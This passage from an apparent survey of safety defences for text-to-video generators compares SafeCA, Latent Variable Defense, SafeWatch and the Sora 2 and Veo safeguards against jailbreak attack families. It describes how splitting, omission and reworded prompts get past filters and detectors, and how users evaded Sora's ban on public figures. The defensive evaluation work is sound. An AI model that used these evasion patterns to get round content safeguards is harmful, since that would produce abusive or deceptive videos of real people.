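Attention masking accounts for nearly two thirds of the total reduction. The semantic adapter lowers the rate by another 3.9 points, which could be due to chance with 280 prompts. Liang and colleagues write that the adapter mainly restores the quality of clean videos and that it reduces the semantic distance to 0.0316, but in their table that distance rises with every component.

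The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares each frame with the matching frame of the undefended video, and a score of 1 means that they are identical. SafeCA's score of 0.34 means that it changes the pictures substantially even when the prompt is harmless. The new videos may be just as good, because a different arrangement of the same scene would also score low. The small semantic distance suggests that the content stays similar, and motion became slightly smoother by the paper's measure.

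This matters for interpreting the attack results, because a defence that weakened every prompt's influence would also reduce harmful videos by a similar share for every attack. To rule this out, Liang and colleagues would need to show that harmless details survive as well in defended videos as in undefended ones. Their test of harmless prompts used 100 in the style of WebVid, a collection of captioned clips, and included no unusual or borderline requests.

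### How far SafeCA might generalise

The best argument that SafeCA generalises is that it uses normal behaviour as its reference. A new attack can avoid every phrase on a list, but its words must still influence the video through cross-attention. If that influence looks abnormal, SafeCA can weaken it without having seen the attack. The results fit this argument, since SafeCA removed at least as large a share of harmful videos with the four attack methods as with T2VSafetyBench itself.

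However, known attacks did influence the design. The team compared clean prompts with 128 jailbreak prompts from T2VSafetyBench and SafeWatch, which also supplied test prompts, and the paper does not state whether the tests excluded those 128. If all of them were also test prompts, they would make up 22% of the 580 in those two tests. The team also studied how the attack success rate changed with the number of steps, blocks and clean prompts. This probably makes the results only slightly too favourable, because the jailbreak prompts helped choose a few settings and were not stored as examples for the defence to look up.

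The unusual attention might reflect odd wording, which is common in jailbreak prompts but could have the same effect in a harmless request. Liang and colleagues describe their clean prompts as similar in scale and meaning to the jailbreaks, but a stricter test would use harmless prompts with equally odd wording. If SafeCA damped those just as strongly, it would be detecting odd wording, and an attack in ordinary language could get through.

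Omission is the clearest example of such an attack. A prompt about two men arguing may produce normal attention while the generator adds a fight from what it learned in training. SafeCA's tests include three search attacks and one based on disguise, but none built around splitting or omission. Liang and colleagues expect limited coverage of complicated prompts and of harm implied over long stretches of time.

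### Extending SafeCA to closed models

Liang and colleagues propose a variant for commercial generators, whose attention outsiders cannot inspect. It traces abnormal attention to the words that caused it, then removes or replaces those words before sending the prompt to the closed model. The attention signal would have to come from an open generator, so the variant assumes that the same words are problematic in both models. It also requires running at least part of the generation on the open model, so the 0.1-second figure may not apply.

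The only evidence is one example, in which Sora produced a sexualised video from a prompt for a beach scene and an acceptable one after the team changed the prompt. The new prompt is a fluent sentence with several changes, so someone or something must have rewritten it after the risky words were found, but the paper does not explain how. The paper names Sora, Kling and Luma as commercial test systems but gives no attack success rate for any of them. Without such a rate, or a comparison with a language model that rewrites the prompt directly, readers cannot tell whether the attention signal helped.

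## Latent Variable Defense and SafeWatch: detecting unsafe video

A detector can check the generated video instead of the prompt or the generator's attention. A jailbreak succeeds only if the harm appears in the video, however the prompt is worded, so a perfect detector would stop every attack family without being trained on any of them.

Real detectors miss some harmful videos. With one in place, an attack prompt succeeds with probability

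Pr[harmful video gets through] = Pr[video is harmful] × Pr[detector misses it, given that it is harmful].

Detection is independent of the attack only if the second factor is the same for every attack. It may not be, because the prompt also affects features of the harmful video such as its style and how long the harm lasts. An attack could therefore raise the miss rate by producing unfamiliar videos, even if its designer did not know about the detector.

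### Voting on an unfinished clip

*Towards Understanding Unsafe Video Generation* (Pang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) proposes Latent Variable Defense (LVD), which checks whether a clip is unsafe while the model is still generating it. LVD uses the early steps of the denoising process. Each step processes all the frames at once, so even the first steps contain a rough version of the clip's ending.

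At step t, removing all of the predicted noise ε from the unfinished clip z_t at once gives an estimate of the finished clip:

ẑ₀ = (z_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε) / √ᾱ_t,

where ᾱ_t is a number between 0 and 1 that is smaller when the clip is noisier. The decoder turns the estimate into frames, and a video classifier trained for that step votes 1 for unsafe or 0 for safe. LVD assumes a sampling method that adds no new randomness along the way, so that the unfinished clip already determines the finished one.

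The operator chooses the number of steps to check, η, and a threshold, λ. LVD blocks the video if the votes s₁ to s_η satisfy

s₁ + s₂ + … + s_η ≥ λη.

Suppose η = 5, λ = 0.6 and the five votes are 1, 0, 1, 1, 0. The total is 3, which meets the limit of 0.6 × 5 = 3, so LVD stops the generator after five of its 50 steps. With λ = 1, LVD would stop the generator only if all five detectors voted unsafe, so generation would continue.

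The paper also describes a shortcut in which LVD can stop as soon as the votes reach λ times the number of steps so far. Taken literally, this would block any video that the first detector flagged, because one vote out of one meets every threshold. On one of the three generators in the study, the first detector wrongly flagged 32% of harmless videos. Waiting for λη votes would avoid this problem and could still save some steps.

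### The videos behind LVD

Pang and colleagues had to build their own dataset. They took prompts that other researchers had collected from the forum 4chan and the prompt-sharing site Lexica, and ran them on MagicTime, an open generator for time-lapse videos. After removing duplicates and poor clips, they had 2,112 videos, which they grouped by content into five categories. The 403 people they surveyed in the United States consistently judged 937 of the videos unsafe. The researchers themselves then labelled videos from two other open generators, AnimateDiff and VideoCrafter2.

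Of the 937 videos, 590 were distorted or weird, 579 terrifying, 445 pornographic, 204 violent or bloody and 39 political, with many in more than one category. The largest category includes twisted faces and figures, some of which are probably rendering failures rather than content an operator would forbid. Misinformation, discrimination and most kinds of crime have no category of their own.

LVD needs a separate detector for each category and step, or 250 per generator if it covers all 50 steps. Training one detector took less than ten minutes, so a full set would take at most about 42 hours. LVD is not model-agnostic, because it needs access to the generator's internal values and each set of detectors is trained for one generator.

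### Accuracy, speed and false alarms

The table shows the results with the best threshold for each number of steps. Pang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) gave the generation times in an earlier version of the paper.

| Generator | Steps and threshold | Harmful videos caught | Harmless videos passed | Accuracy | Generation time used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MagicTime | 5, λ = 1 | 87% | 95% | 91% | 8 of 85 seconds |
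| MagicTime | 20, λ = 0.6 | 99% | 98% | 99% | 34 of 85 seconds |
| AnimateDiff | 5, λ = 1 | 85% | 97% | 91% | 3 of 27 seconds |
| AnimateDiff | 20, λ = 0.6 | 95% | 88% | 92% | 11 of 27 seconds |
| VideoCrafter2 | 5, λ = 1 | 75% | 93% | 84% | 5 of 57 seconds |
| VideoCrafter2 | 20, λ = 0.6 | 94% | 87% | 91% | 23 of 57 seconds |

LVD cuts computation tenfold at five steps, but there it missed between 13% and 25% of harmful videos. Its highest accuracies come at 20 steps, where it cuts computation by about 60%. These reductions apply only to blocked videos, since harmless ones still have to run to the end. The reported times also seem to leave out decoding and classifying each estimate, which LVD has to do for harmless requests too.

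These accuracies may be somewhat too high, because Pang's team chose the thresholds using the same videos on which the table's results are based. Some test videos may also have been used for training. The team describes the test sets as 20% of the unsafe videos, which would be about 190 for each generator, but the sets contain 203, 297 and 307, and the team does not explain the difference.

Half the test videos were harmful, whereas most requests to a real service are not. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 requests to VideoCrafter2 would produce harmful videos. At 20 steps, LVD would catch 94 of them. If it flagged ordinary videos as often as it flagged the harmless test videos, it would also block 1,287 harmless requests, so more than nine out of ten blocks would be mistakes.

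Pang's team compared LVD with Unsafe Diffusion, a filter for finished images, which they adapted to video by giving it the same type of classifier. On MagicTime, the adapted filter caught 98% of the harmful videos but passed only 56% of the harmless ones, for an accuracy of 77%. A finished video presumably contains at least as much information as a blurry estimate of it, so LVD's advantage more likely comes from combining many votes. With only one step, LVD's accuracy was 81% on MagicTime, and on VideoCrafter2 it was lower than the filter's (72% against 80%). A group of detectors voting on the finished video might therefore do as well as LVD, but would save no computation.

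### Attack prompts and starting images

To test LVD against jailbreaks, Pang and colleagues used 385 prompts from four versions of SneakyPrompt, a search attack on image generators' filters. They removed the attempts that produced harmless videos and measured how well LVD recognised the rest. At 20 steps, accuracy was between 91% and 99% for every version and generator. This supports the idea that a detector can ignore a prompt's wording.

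The paper's conclusion that attack prompts do not reduce detection performance is too strong. On MagicTime at 20 steps, three of the four versions lowered accuracy from 99% to 91–93%. At three steps, accuracy was 78–86%, compared with 90% on the main test set. All the prompts also belong to the search family, and none was tuned against LVD.

Switching the input from text to images lowered detection more than the attack prompts did. AnimateDiff and VideoCrafter2 can both start from an image, so the team gave them unsafe images and reused the detectors trained on text prompts. On AnimateDiff, with five steps and a threshold of 1, LVD caught 48% of the harmful videos made from images, compared with 85% of those made from text. With 20 steps and a threshold of 0.6, it caught 87%, compared with 95%. VideoCrafter2 showed no such drop. The miss rate can therefore depend heavily on how someone uses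 a generator, even with the same detectors.

### SafeWatch: checking a video against written policies

SafeWatch needs only the finished video, so it works with any text-to-video model. The operator writes each policy in ordinary language, with definitions and examples. For each policy, SafeWatch returns a flag showing whether the video breaks it. It also describes the video and explains its decisions. An operator can change a rule by rewriting the policy, whereas LVD would need new detectors.

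Chen and colleagues built SafeWatch by further training InternVL2-8B, a multimodal language model with eight billion parameters. A small network first divides the video into events, and SafeWatch takes one frame from each. It then processes the policies in parallel, giving each the same position relative to the video, because a policy's place in a long list can bias such models. For each policy, it keeps only the frame patches that seem most relevant. Discarding up to 90% of the patches lowered accuracy by less than 1%.

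The next table gives average accuracy, in per cent, on real and generated videos from SafeWatch-Bench.

| Detector | Real videos | Generated videos |
|---|---|---|
| SafeWatch | 72.6 | 72.0 |
| GPT-4o | 43.4 | 44.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.5 | 42.8 |
| InternVL2-8B, before further training | 29.1 | 34.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 24.6 | 26.7 |
| LlavaGuard-34B | 20.1 | 22.9 |

These scores measure whether a detector identified the right policy, which is harder than separating safe videos from unsafe ones. When Chen's team asked only for a safe-or-unsafe flag and the labels, GPT-4o scored 82.2% and SafeWatch 91.4%. SafeWatch's lead shrank from about 29 points to nine. The smaller gap is probably more relevant to an operator who only needs to decide whether to release a video.

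SafeWatch also benefited from training on data from the same benchmark. Ordinary fine-tuning on that data, without SafeWatch's handling of policies and patches, raised InternVL2-8B from 29.1% to 62.0%. About three quarters of the total improvement therefore came from the training data, and the rest from SafeWatch's design and later training stages.

SafeWatch's results on three policies absent from its training data better show how it handles new rules. It scored 81.8% on child safety, 87.8% on firearms and 78.5% on road accidents, while the best general-purpose model scored 77.0%, 86.9% and 67.3%. SafeWatch can evidently apply a policy it has not trained on, but its lead is much smaller than in the main test. It is also somewhat sensitive to how the operator writes the rules, since its accuracy was 64.7% after the team reordered and rephrased the policies.

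SafeWatch-Bench uses openly harmful prompts, so it does not test defences against jailbreaks. SafeWatch's accuracy on harassment and bullying was 53.3% for generated videos, 18 percentage points lower than for real ones. Chen and colleagues attribute this gap to the generators of the time depicting such behaviour poorly. (They also write that average accuracy was 18% lower on generated videos, but their figures show a drop of only 0.6 points.) If they are right about the cause, better generators could make these scenes easier to recognise. Better generators could also produce kinds of video that SafeWatch has not learned to judge.

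### What a detector can still miss

Sampling frames can still miss brief harm. *SANA-Streaming* (2026), which presents a model for real-time video editing, recommends checking frames from the beginning, middle and end of each output. In a six-second clip, checks at zero, three and six seconds would miss an assault that starts at one second and ends at two. SafeWatch chooses its frames more carefully, but takes only one per event. If a five-second event contains half a second of violence, a randomly chosen frame has a 10% chance of showing it, so SafeWatch depends on its event network to mark that moment as a separate event.

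The event network finds boundaries fairly well. On 74 test videos, its F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false boundaries, was 94.6 out of 100, compared with 87.8 for the better of two general tools. The test did not measure how often the single frame taken from each event shows the harm.

A detector can also identify every important object and still misclassify what happens. *SafeGen-Bench* gives the example of a starting image with hands next to a knife, which could lead to a cooking video or to someone getting hurt. SafeWatch processes its frames in order, so it can follow a sequence of events, but it could miss the split swear word on the billboard if both halves fell within one event. LVD's classifiers process video rather than separate frames, which should help with motion, but none of LVD's five categories covers harm that arises from the order of events.

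Categories absent from training are a bigger problem for LVD than for SafeWatch, which allows the operator to describe a new category. Pang and colleagues acknowledge that LVD may miss new kinds of unsafe video. But a written rule cannot supply knowledge that the detector lacks. Under a policy against false news, for example, SafeWatch would need to know whether the event in a realistic video took place, and Chen and colleagues concede that such detectors cannot directly verify facts. SafeWatch has to rely on suspicious visual details and context, which may become less useful as generators improve.

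### SafeLens and accuracy in 2026

*Robotic Video World Models*, a survey from January 2026, describes safeguards for video generators as far less developed than those for language models. In May, Nahin, Askari and colleagues (2026) presented a successor to SafeWatch in *SafeLens*. They report that it outperforms SafeWatch, the newer detector OmniGuard-7B, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on real and generated video, while using less compute.

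SafeLens examines difficult videos more thoroughly. In its fast stage, a small classifier takes the internal values of a multimodal language model as input, while another model captions the sampled frames. If the result is not reliable enough, a slow stage reasons in writing about the captions and the classifier's scores before deciding. SafeLens samples at most one frame per second, so both stages can miss a brief act.

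Nahin and colleagues also found wrong labels when they checked random videos from the SafeWatch dataset. Only 6.5% of that dataset, about 130,000 videos, was public. They estimated how training on each one would affect the model's errors on a validation set. They kept a video only if it reduced errors on average for validation videos of its own category and did not increase errors on the validation set as a whole. This left 48,000 videos, about 37% of the public data.

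The validation set was the test portion of SafeWatch's real videos, so SafeLens's results on those videos are not fully independent. The team did not use the generated test videos in this selection, so the results on them are better evidence. The label errors also make SafeWatch's own results harder to interpret. If its test labels contain similar mistakes, a perfect detector would score below 100%, and a detector trained on data with the same mistakes could score higher by repeating them.

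No single figure describes how accurate video detectors are now. LVD scored 91% to 99% on three older open generators and five categories, while SafeWatch scored 72% at choosing the right policy on a much broader set of videos. SafeLens reportedly improves on SafeWatch, but a higher score on the same benchmark would not show how many successful jailbreaks it catches on a current generator. To measure that, researchers would have to run several attack families on the generator and report the detector's miss rate for each, along with its false alarms on harmless videos.

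## Sora 2 and Veo 3.1: the safeguards of commercial services

A company that runs its own generator can filter the training data, check the prompt and inspect the finished video. OpenAI and Google do all three and have published descriptions of their safeguards. For Sora 2, OpenAI also reported how many unsafe videos its checks blocked and how many harmless ones they let through.

### From prompt to video on Sora 2

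OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) describes two rounds of checks. In the first, classifiers examine the prompt and any uploaded image, and the service refuses the request if they find a violation. In the second, other models examine the finished video's frames, a written description of the scene and a transcript of the audio. These models include classifiers for child sexual abuse material and a multimodal language model that OpenAI trained to reason about its content policies. The second round should catch violating videos whose prompts got past the first.

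The transcript lets OpenAI check for spoken threats and slurs, which T2VShield would miss because it does not examine audio. However, the system card describes only blocking and mentions no equivalent of the prompt rewriting in T2VShield and TrajShield, so a user whose prompt fails a check apparently gets no video rather than a safer one.

Real people need separate rules, because a classifier cannot tell from a video whether the person in it agreed to appear. At launch, OpenAI did not allow text prompts to produce public figures. Other real people could appear only if they had opted in through a "cameo", a short video they uploaded of themselves. Videos of real people went through extra checks for nudity, graphic violence and some kinds of fraud. OpenAI later renamed cameos "characters". According to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely*, people could see and delete any video featuring their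 character, including other users' drafts, and could turn on stricter limits on, for example, embarrassing situations.

Other safeguards apply after a video is generated. OpenAI attached C2PA metadata, a standard record of a file's origin, to every video and put a visible moving watermark on downloads. Users could report videos, and OpenAI used automated tools and human reviewers to find patterns of misuse, remove content and penalise accounts. These safeguards do not lower the attack success rate as papers measure it, because a watermarked video of a beating still counts as a successful jailbreak. But account penalties could hinder search attacks, because someone who submits hundreds of variants of a prompt may lose access before one works.

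### Google's account of Veo

*Veo*, Google's technical report on Veo 3, lists as safeguards filtered training data, filters in the released product and SynthID, Google's digital watermark. According to Google Cloud's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines*, the service filters prompts for categories such as violence and sexual content.

Google also considers harmful content that the user did not request. It gives the example of a prompt for a video of a civil conflict, which might produce extreme gore. During development, Google used a classifier that judges the prompt and the video together, because a prompt and a video that are each harmless alone can be insulting together.

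A team separate from the model's developers runs the tests that inform Google's release decisions. It keeps its attack prompts out of the training and development data, which makes the test harder than one with familiar prompts. Google DeepMind's *Veo 3 Model Card* adds that internal and external specialists red-teamed the model, meaning they tried to make it produce forbidden results.

But the Veo 3 technical report gives no rates for unsafe videos or over-refusal. It states only that the safeguards reduced violations and that Google addressed specific problems before launch. Similarly, Google DeepMind's *Veo 2 Model Card* described violation rates as "low" with filters on both prompts and videos.

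These documents also predate Veo 3.1. The Decoder's *Google's Veo 3.1 update delivers sharper visuals* reported that the new version replaced Veo 3 in Google's video tool Flow about five months after Veo 3 came out. Google DeepMind's *Veo 3.1 Lite Model Card*, which covers a cheaper variant, refers readers to the Veo 3 card for acceptable usage.

### Which services still operate

OpenAI announced on March 24, 2026, that it would close Sora, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Discontinuing Sora AI Video App* (2026). A notice on OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) states that the product has been unavailable since April 26. OpenAI has not announced a successor, but it plans to use its video techniques to train robots, according to PocketGamer.biz's *OpenAI shuts down Sora video-generation app less than two years after launch*.

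Veo 3.1 is still available. In June 2026 Google told developers that it would shut down Veo 2 and Veo 3.0 at the end of the month and directed them to Veo 3.1. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which copies Google's announcements, lists no shutdown notice for Veo 3.1 between October 27 and December 3.

Google has introduced another video generator, Gemini Omni Flash, in the Gemini app, YouTube and Flow. It accepts images, audio and video as well as text, and users can edit a video by describing the changes they want. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026) lists filters, SynthID and automated red-teaming, but gives no safety figures. Google has also restricted the model's ability to change what people say in a video. *Google announces Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (Oberoi, 2026) reports that the version released in November can make 15-second clips. Longer clips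 leave more room for a scene to turn harmful, and attackers can use the additional input types and the editing in ways that a test of text prompts does not cover.

### Unsafe videos blocked and harmless videos allowed

OpenAI tested Sora 2's safeguards with thousands of attack prompts collected through red-teaming. Its own staff and outside members of its Red Team Network both did red-teaming, though the system card does not specify who wrote the test prompts. OpenAI ran the prompts on a "helpful-only" version of Sora 2, presumably one that follows requests without refusing, and then applied its production checks to the resulting videos.

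| Content | Unsafe videos blocked | Harmless videos allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 99.7% | 94.6% |
| Nudity and sexual content, with a real person's likeness | 98.4% | 97.6% |
| Extremism and hate | 96.8% | 99.1% |
| Nudity and sexual content, without a real person's likeness | 96.0% | 96.2% |
| Forbidden political persuasion | 95.5% | 98.7% |
| Violence and gore | 95.1% | 97.0% |

The two columns need to be read together, because a check that blocked every video would score 100% in the first and 0% in the second. Self-harm has the highest score for blocking and the lowest for allowing harmless videos, which would be consistent with OpenAI setting a stricter threshold there. Sexual content with a real person's likeness scores better in both columns than sexual content without one, which a stricter threshold alone would not explain. Either the checks detect it more reliably or the test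 videos were easier to classify.

As with LVD, even a low rate of false alarms means many harmless videos are blocked when most requests are harmless. If 100 of 10,000 videos showed forbidden violence, OpenAI's checks would block 95 of them and 297 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so about three in four blocks would be mistakes. The real proportion may be lower, because the harmless test videos also seem to have come from attack prompts, so they probably resemble forbidden videos more than everyday videos do.

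Both columns cover only the checks on finished videos. The prompt filter would stop some unsafe requests earlier, so the full system should let through fewer unsafe videos than the first column implies. But the prompt filter also blocks some safe requests, which would add to the over-refusals in the second column.

OpenAI also used what it learned from red-teaming to tune its prompt filters, blocklists and classifier thresholds. It does not say whether it kept the test prompts separate from this tuning, so the rates may be somewhat too favourable.

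The table does not show how often Sora 2 generated an unsafe video, whether or not it was then blocked. OpenAI later reported the equivalent figure for images in *ChatGPT Images 2.5*, where 77.0% of attack prompts to one model led to safe images. The safeguards blocked an unsafe image for 21.9% of prompts and let one through for 1.09%. They therefore caught about 95% of unsafe images, close to the rate for violent videos on Sora 2, while only about 1% of attack prompts succeeded. Only the 1% is comparable to an attack success rate, because the 95% excludes prompts that led to safe images.

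### Comparison with an outside test

In the test of TrajShield, Zou and colleagues also measured how often plain unsafe prompts succeeded without it. The rate was 90.71% on Sora 2 and 70.29% on Veo 3.1. These are the rates for six of the 14 categories, each based on 50 prompts from T2VSafetyBench:

| Category | Sora 2 | Veo 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Pornography | 96% | 44% |
| Violence | 92% | 88% |
| Gore | 100% | 92% |
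| Public figures | 92% | 84% |
| Political sensitivity | 88% | 80% |
| Copyright | 74% | 12% |

The results for Sora 2 are very hard to reconcile with OpenAI's. Even if all 100 prompts for violence and gore produced unsafe videos, checks that worked as well as they did in OpenAI's own test would let through about five, but Zou and colleagues counted 96. Veo has no published rate for comparison, although 70.29% does not seem low.

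The benchmark counts copyright violations and political content as harmful, while OpenAI's table has no row for copyright and covers only certain political content. This difference does not explain the discrepancy, because the average rises to about 92% on Sora 2 and 74% on Veo 3.1 when those two categories are excluded.

The automatic judge does not explain the gap either, because the human annotators' totals were almost the same. The study measured whether a video contained the intended kind of harm, not whether it broke the company's rules. A bloody horror-film scene might count as gore in the benchmark and still be acceptable to OpenAI. This explanation seems weaker for pornography, since OpenAI listed nudity and sexual content among its prohibited categories. If Zou and colleagues have kept the videos, other raters could check them against OpenAI's written policies.

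The choice of prompts affects the result. When the same team used 50 descriptions from SafeWatch-Bench, Sora 2's rate was no higher than 44%. But the difference between OpenAI's prompts and the benchmark's should shift the results in the opposite direction, because OpenAI's come from red-teamers trying to evade the safeguards, while the benchmark's are plain requests. OpenAI could test this by running its checks on the benchmark's prompts, which are public, but outside researchers cannot run the reverse test without OpenAI's prompts.

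The access route could explain much more. The main text of the TrajShield paper does not state whether the team used Sora's app, OpenAI's developer interface or another company's service. OpenAI's system card describes safeguards for its website and app and mentions developer access only as a plan. If the team's route had weaker checks on finished videos, the two tests measured different systems. Google tested Veo 3 with "the recommended safety filters in place", which suggests other settings were possible. Zou and colleagues could resolve this by publishing the services and settings they used.

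The safeguards may also have changed between OpenAI's test in 2025 and the outside test, published in May 2026. Of these possibilities, a different access route seems the most likely main cause, because it could produce a gap this large even if both sides measured correctly. Researchers can still repeat the test on Veo 3.1 with a documented access route and settings, but they can no longer do so on the Sora app, so an explanation for Sora would have to come from saved videos and records.

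### Failures after launch

The safeguards also failed in real use, though news reports cannot show how often. The ban on public figures was easy to evade, according to *OpenAI Shuts Down Sora Social App After Six Months*. Users made videos of Martin Luther King Jr. and Robin Williams, and the men's daughters publicly asked them to stop. Users also generated copyrighted characters such as Mario and Pikachu. *OpenAI's Sora 2 exposes teens to violent, racist and harmful content*, an investigation by the campaign group Ekō, concluded that teenagers were still exposed to harmful content after OpenAI tightened moderation.

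After the celebrity videos drew criticism, OpenAI stopped letting users generate celebrities' likenesses or voices without express consent, MacRumors reported. The system card had already excluded public figures from text-to-video generation, so the change probably closed gaps in the original rule or its enforcement. The card has no guidance on how an opt-in rule should apply to people who have died, such as King and Williams. MacRumors partly attributes the app's loss of popularity to the new restrictions.

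## How far each defence carries over to other attacks

The defences in Sora and Veo had to handle any prompt a user typed, but researchers have tested most others against only one or two kinds of jailbreak. In the table, a defence counts as tested against an attack family if someone has published a separate result for that family on generated video. The table also gives the number of attack methods used for each result.

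| Defence | Disguise | Search | Splitting | Omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | untested | tested, 1 method | untested | untested |
| Toxic-BERT, retraining, simple video checks | untested | untested | untested | untested |
| T2VShield | untested | untested | untested | untested |
| TrajShield | tested, 1 method | tested, 1 method | tested, 1 method | tested, 1 method |
| SAFREE | untested | tested, 4 methods | untested | untested |
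| VideoEraser | untested | tested, 4 methods | untested | untested |
| SafeCA | tested, 1 method | tested, 3 methods | untested | untested |
| Latent Variable Defense | untested | tested, 1 method | untested | untested |
| SafeWatch | untested | untested | untested | untested |
| Commercial services' own safeguards | tested, 1 method | tested, 1 method | tested, 1 method | tested, 1 method |

T2VShield's row is all "untested" because its paper reports only a pooled rate for T2VSafetyBench.

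The tested cells also differ in how much evidence they provide. The results for SAFREE and VideoEraser come almost entirely from prompts for nudity on one older generator. The last row comes from TrajShield's experiments, in which the services had no defence beyond any safeguards they already had. On Sora, the splitting and omission methods each succeeded more than nine times in ten, so a full row does not mean that a defence is strong.

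TrajShield and SafeCA are the most broadly tested of the added defences, but their results cannot be compared directly. The three prompt sources they share are T2VSafetyBench, SafeWatch and the disguise method DACA, but the selections from these sources differ. Zou and colleagues used mostly plain requests, while Liang and colleagues describe their prompts as jailbreaks. TrajShield's rates are also for commercial generators and SafeCA's for open ones, and neither paper tests the other's defence.

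### The same defences in two papers

Liang and colleagues tested several defences twice, publishing the earlier results with T2VShield in 2025 and the later ones with SafeCA in 2026. Comparing the two sets gives some idea of how much a result depends on the experiment. All figures below are attack success rates on T2VSafetyBench prompts, in per cent.

| Generator and defence | Earlier test | Later test |
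|---|---|---|
| Open-Sora, none | 52.9 | 52.32 |
| Open-Sora, keyword list | 42.1 | 50.12 |
| Open-Sora, SAFREE | not reported | 38.15 |
| Open-Sora, T2VShield | 17.2 or 22.4 | 29.53 |
| CogVideoX or CogVideo, none | 55.6 | 62.14 |
| CogVideoX or CogVideo, keyword list | 44.1 | 49.29 |
| CogVideoX or CogVideo, SAFREE | 55.3 | 36.51 |
| CogVideoX or CogVideo, T2VShield | 22.4 | 34.29 |

Open-Sora's undefended rates were almost identical in the two tests, both of which used 280 prompts and GPT-4o as the judge. Harder prompts or a stricter judge are therefore unlikely to explain T2VShield's higher rate on Open-Sora. Chance cannot explain a rise from 17.2% to 29.53% either, but if the correct earlier figure is 22.4%, the gap is just within the margin of error for two separate samples of this size.

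Three of T2VShield's authors, including the first, also worked on SafeCA, so a bad setup by an unfamiliar team is a less likely explanation. The SafeCA team may have run only part of T2VShield. In the earlier test of components, T2VShield without its video check had an attack success rate of 29.7% and a GPT-4o risk score of 28.1. The main comparison in the SafeCA paper gives T2VShield 29.73% and 28.17. However, the human ratings do not match (29.3% and 26.16%), and a second earlier test of what seems to be the same version gave 26.3%. A full T2VShield with a weaker language model could also produce a rate near 30%.

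The later paper's running times were probably carried over from the earlier one, so they do not show which version of T2VShield the team ran. The later paper gives T2VShield 17.1 seconds per video, the same as the full system in the earlier paper, and SAFREE 545.1 seconds, against 545.0 before. New tests should have taken longer, because the team reports using an H100 processor for the first set and a slower A40 for the second.

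T2VShield's rate of 29.73% in the main comparison must come from a different set-up from the other rates, such as an average over several runs. With one video for each of 280 prompts, every rate should correspond to a whole number of prompts. The undefended rate and those for SafeCA, SAFREE and the keyword list all do, but 29.73% would be 83.2 prompts. This is consistent with the figure having been reused from the earlier experiment, but it doesn't show that the team left out the video check.

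SAFREE, by contrast, did better in the later test, removing 41% of harmful videos compared with less than 1% in the earlier one. The model version is probably not the main reason. The SafeCA paper writes "CogVideo" but cites the CogVideoX paper, and when Xie and colleagues tested SAFREE on two sizes of CogVideoX, it reduced nudity by similar amounts, 37% and 31%.

How the team applied SAFREE is a more likely explanation. In the earlier test, videos from harmless prompts had exactly the same Fréchet video distance and temporal consistency with and without SAFREE, as expected if it changed almost nothing. In the later test, SAFREE changed harmless videos so much that their structural similarity to the originals was only 0.19. SAFREE depends on a list of forbidden concepts, which neither paper gives in its main text. A list limited to nudity, for example, would cover only 40 of the 280 prompts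 in the earlier test. The later result is closer to what other teams have found, so the earlier figure of 55.3% should carry little weight.

The earlier paper also describes SAFREE as hard to apply to Open-Sora because the method needs access to intermediate values. The later paper reports a rate for SAFREE on Open-Sora but doesn't explain how the team overcame this problem.

The keyword list lowered the rate by about 11 points on both generators in the earlier test, but by 13 points on CogVideo and only two on Open-Sora in the later one. The later gap is odd because the list blocks the same prompts on both generators. It would make sense only if Open-Sora had rarely turned those prompts into harmful videos.

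These discrepancies are larger than some of the differences papers use to rank defences. SafeCA's 23.41% on Open-Sora is better than T2VShield's 29.53% in the same paper, but worse than the 17.2% in T2VShield's main test and about equal to the 22.4%. Rankings also change with the subject. In tests on nudity, VideoEraser beat SAFREE on every collection of jailbreaks. In SafeCA's main comparison, which covers many kinds of harm, SAFREE did better, with 39.64% to VideoEraser's 43.25%.

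### Whether new attacks weaken a defence

Researchers often argue that existing defences fail when the attack changes. The share of harmful videos that a defence removes is a fairer measure of this than the rate it leaves, because some attacks rarely work even without a defence:

share removed = 1 − (rate with defence / rate without defence).

The next table applies this to the later paper's results. The SafeWatch prompts are more openly harmful, and some contain risky terms the team added.

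| Defence | Removed, T2VSafetyBench | Removed, SafeWatch |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 16% | 32% |
| SAFREE | 27% | 41% |
| VideoEraser | 20% | 46% |
| T2VShield | 45% | 47% |
| SafeCA | 56% | 53% |

The three defences that rely on a list of words or concepts all did much better when the harm was easier to recognise. T2VShield and SafeCA each did about equally well on both sets. Each percentage is based on at most 152 harmful videos, so small differences mean little, but the contrast between the two groups of defences is fairly clear.

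The keyword list, however, did no worse against optimised prompts than against ordinary benchmark prompts. Liang and colleagues report that it lowered the success rate of T2V-OptJail, a method that optimises prompts automatically, from 59.29% to 48.57%. It therefore removed 18% of the harmful videos, slightly more than on the benchmark prompts. The paper takes this as evidence that rule-based filters are insufficient against optimised jailbreaks, but the filter was also weak against prompts that had not been optimised.

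SafeCA did at least as well against the four added attack methods as on T2VSafetyBench. TrajShield achieved a reduction of at least 77% on Sora with both the splitting and the omission method, about the same as with plain requests. SAFREE is the best example of a drop in effectiveness. On AnimateDiff, it lowered the average harm score for openly pornographic prompts by 54%, but removed only 17% to 40% of successful jailbreaks for nudity. These figures use different measures, so the size of the drop is uncertain. VideoEraser showed no consistent drop in the same experiments.

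The evidence does not show that defences generally fail on new attacks. Some lose much of their effect, but SafeCA and TrajShield have kept theirs on every attack method tried so far. However, the attack methods in SafeCA's test all started from the harmful prompts in T2VSafetyBench and changed the wording much more than the subject, which makes the test easier for a defence tuned on that benchmark.

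The share removed can also be misleading when a defence leaves about the same attack success rate across attacks. With TrajShield, success rates stayed between roughly 6% and 21%, so the share removed is largest where the undefended generator was most vulnerable. On Kling, TrajShield removed over 75% with the omission method and 66% with plain requests, but this does not mean that omission is easier to stop.

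### Measured failures and likely ones

The clearest measured failure involves a filter that depended on surface features of the wording. *SafeGen-Bench* used Llama Guard, a language model trained to recognise unsafe text, as its text filter. Llama Guard blocked 35% of the original self-harm prompts, but only 9% and 13% after two kinds of alteration removed those features. With around 40 prompts per category, that is a fall from about 14 blocked prompts to four or five. In the misinformation category, it blocked no prompts before or after alteration.

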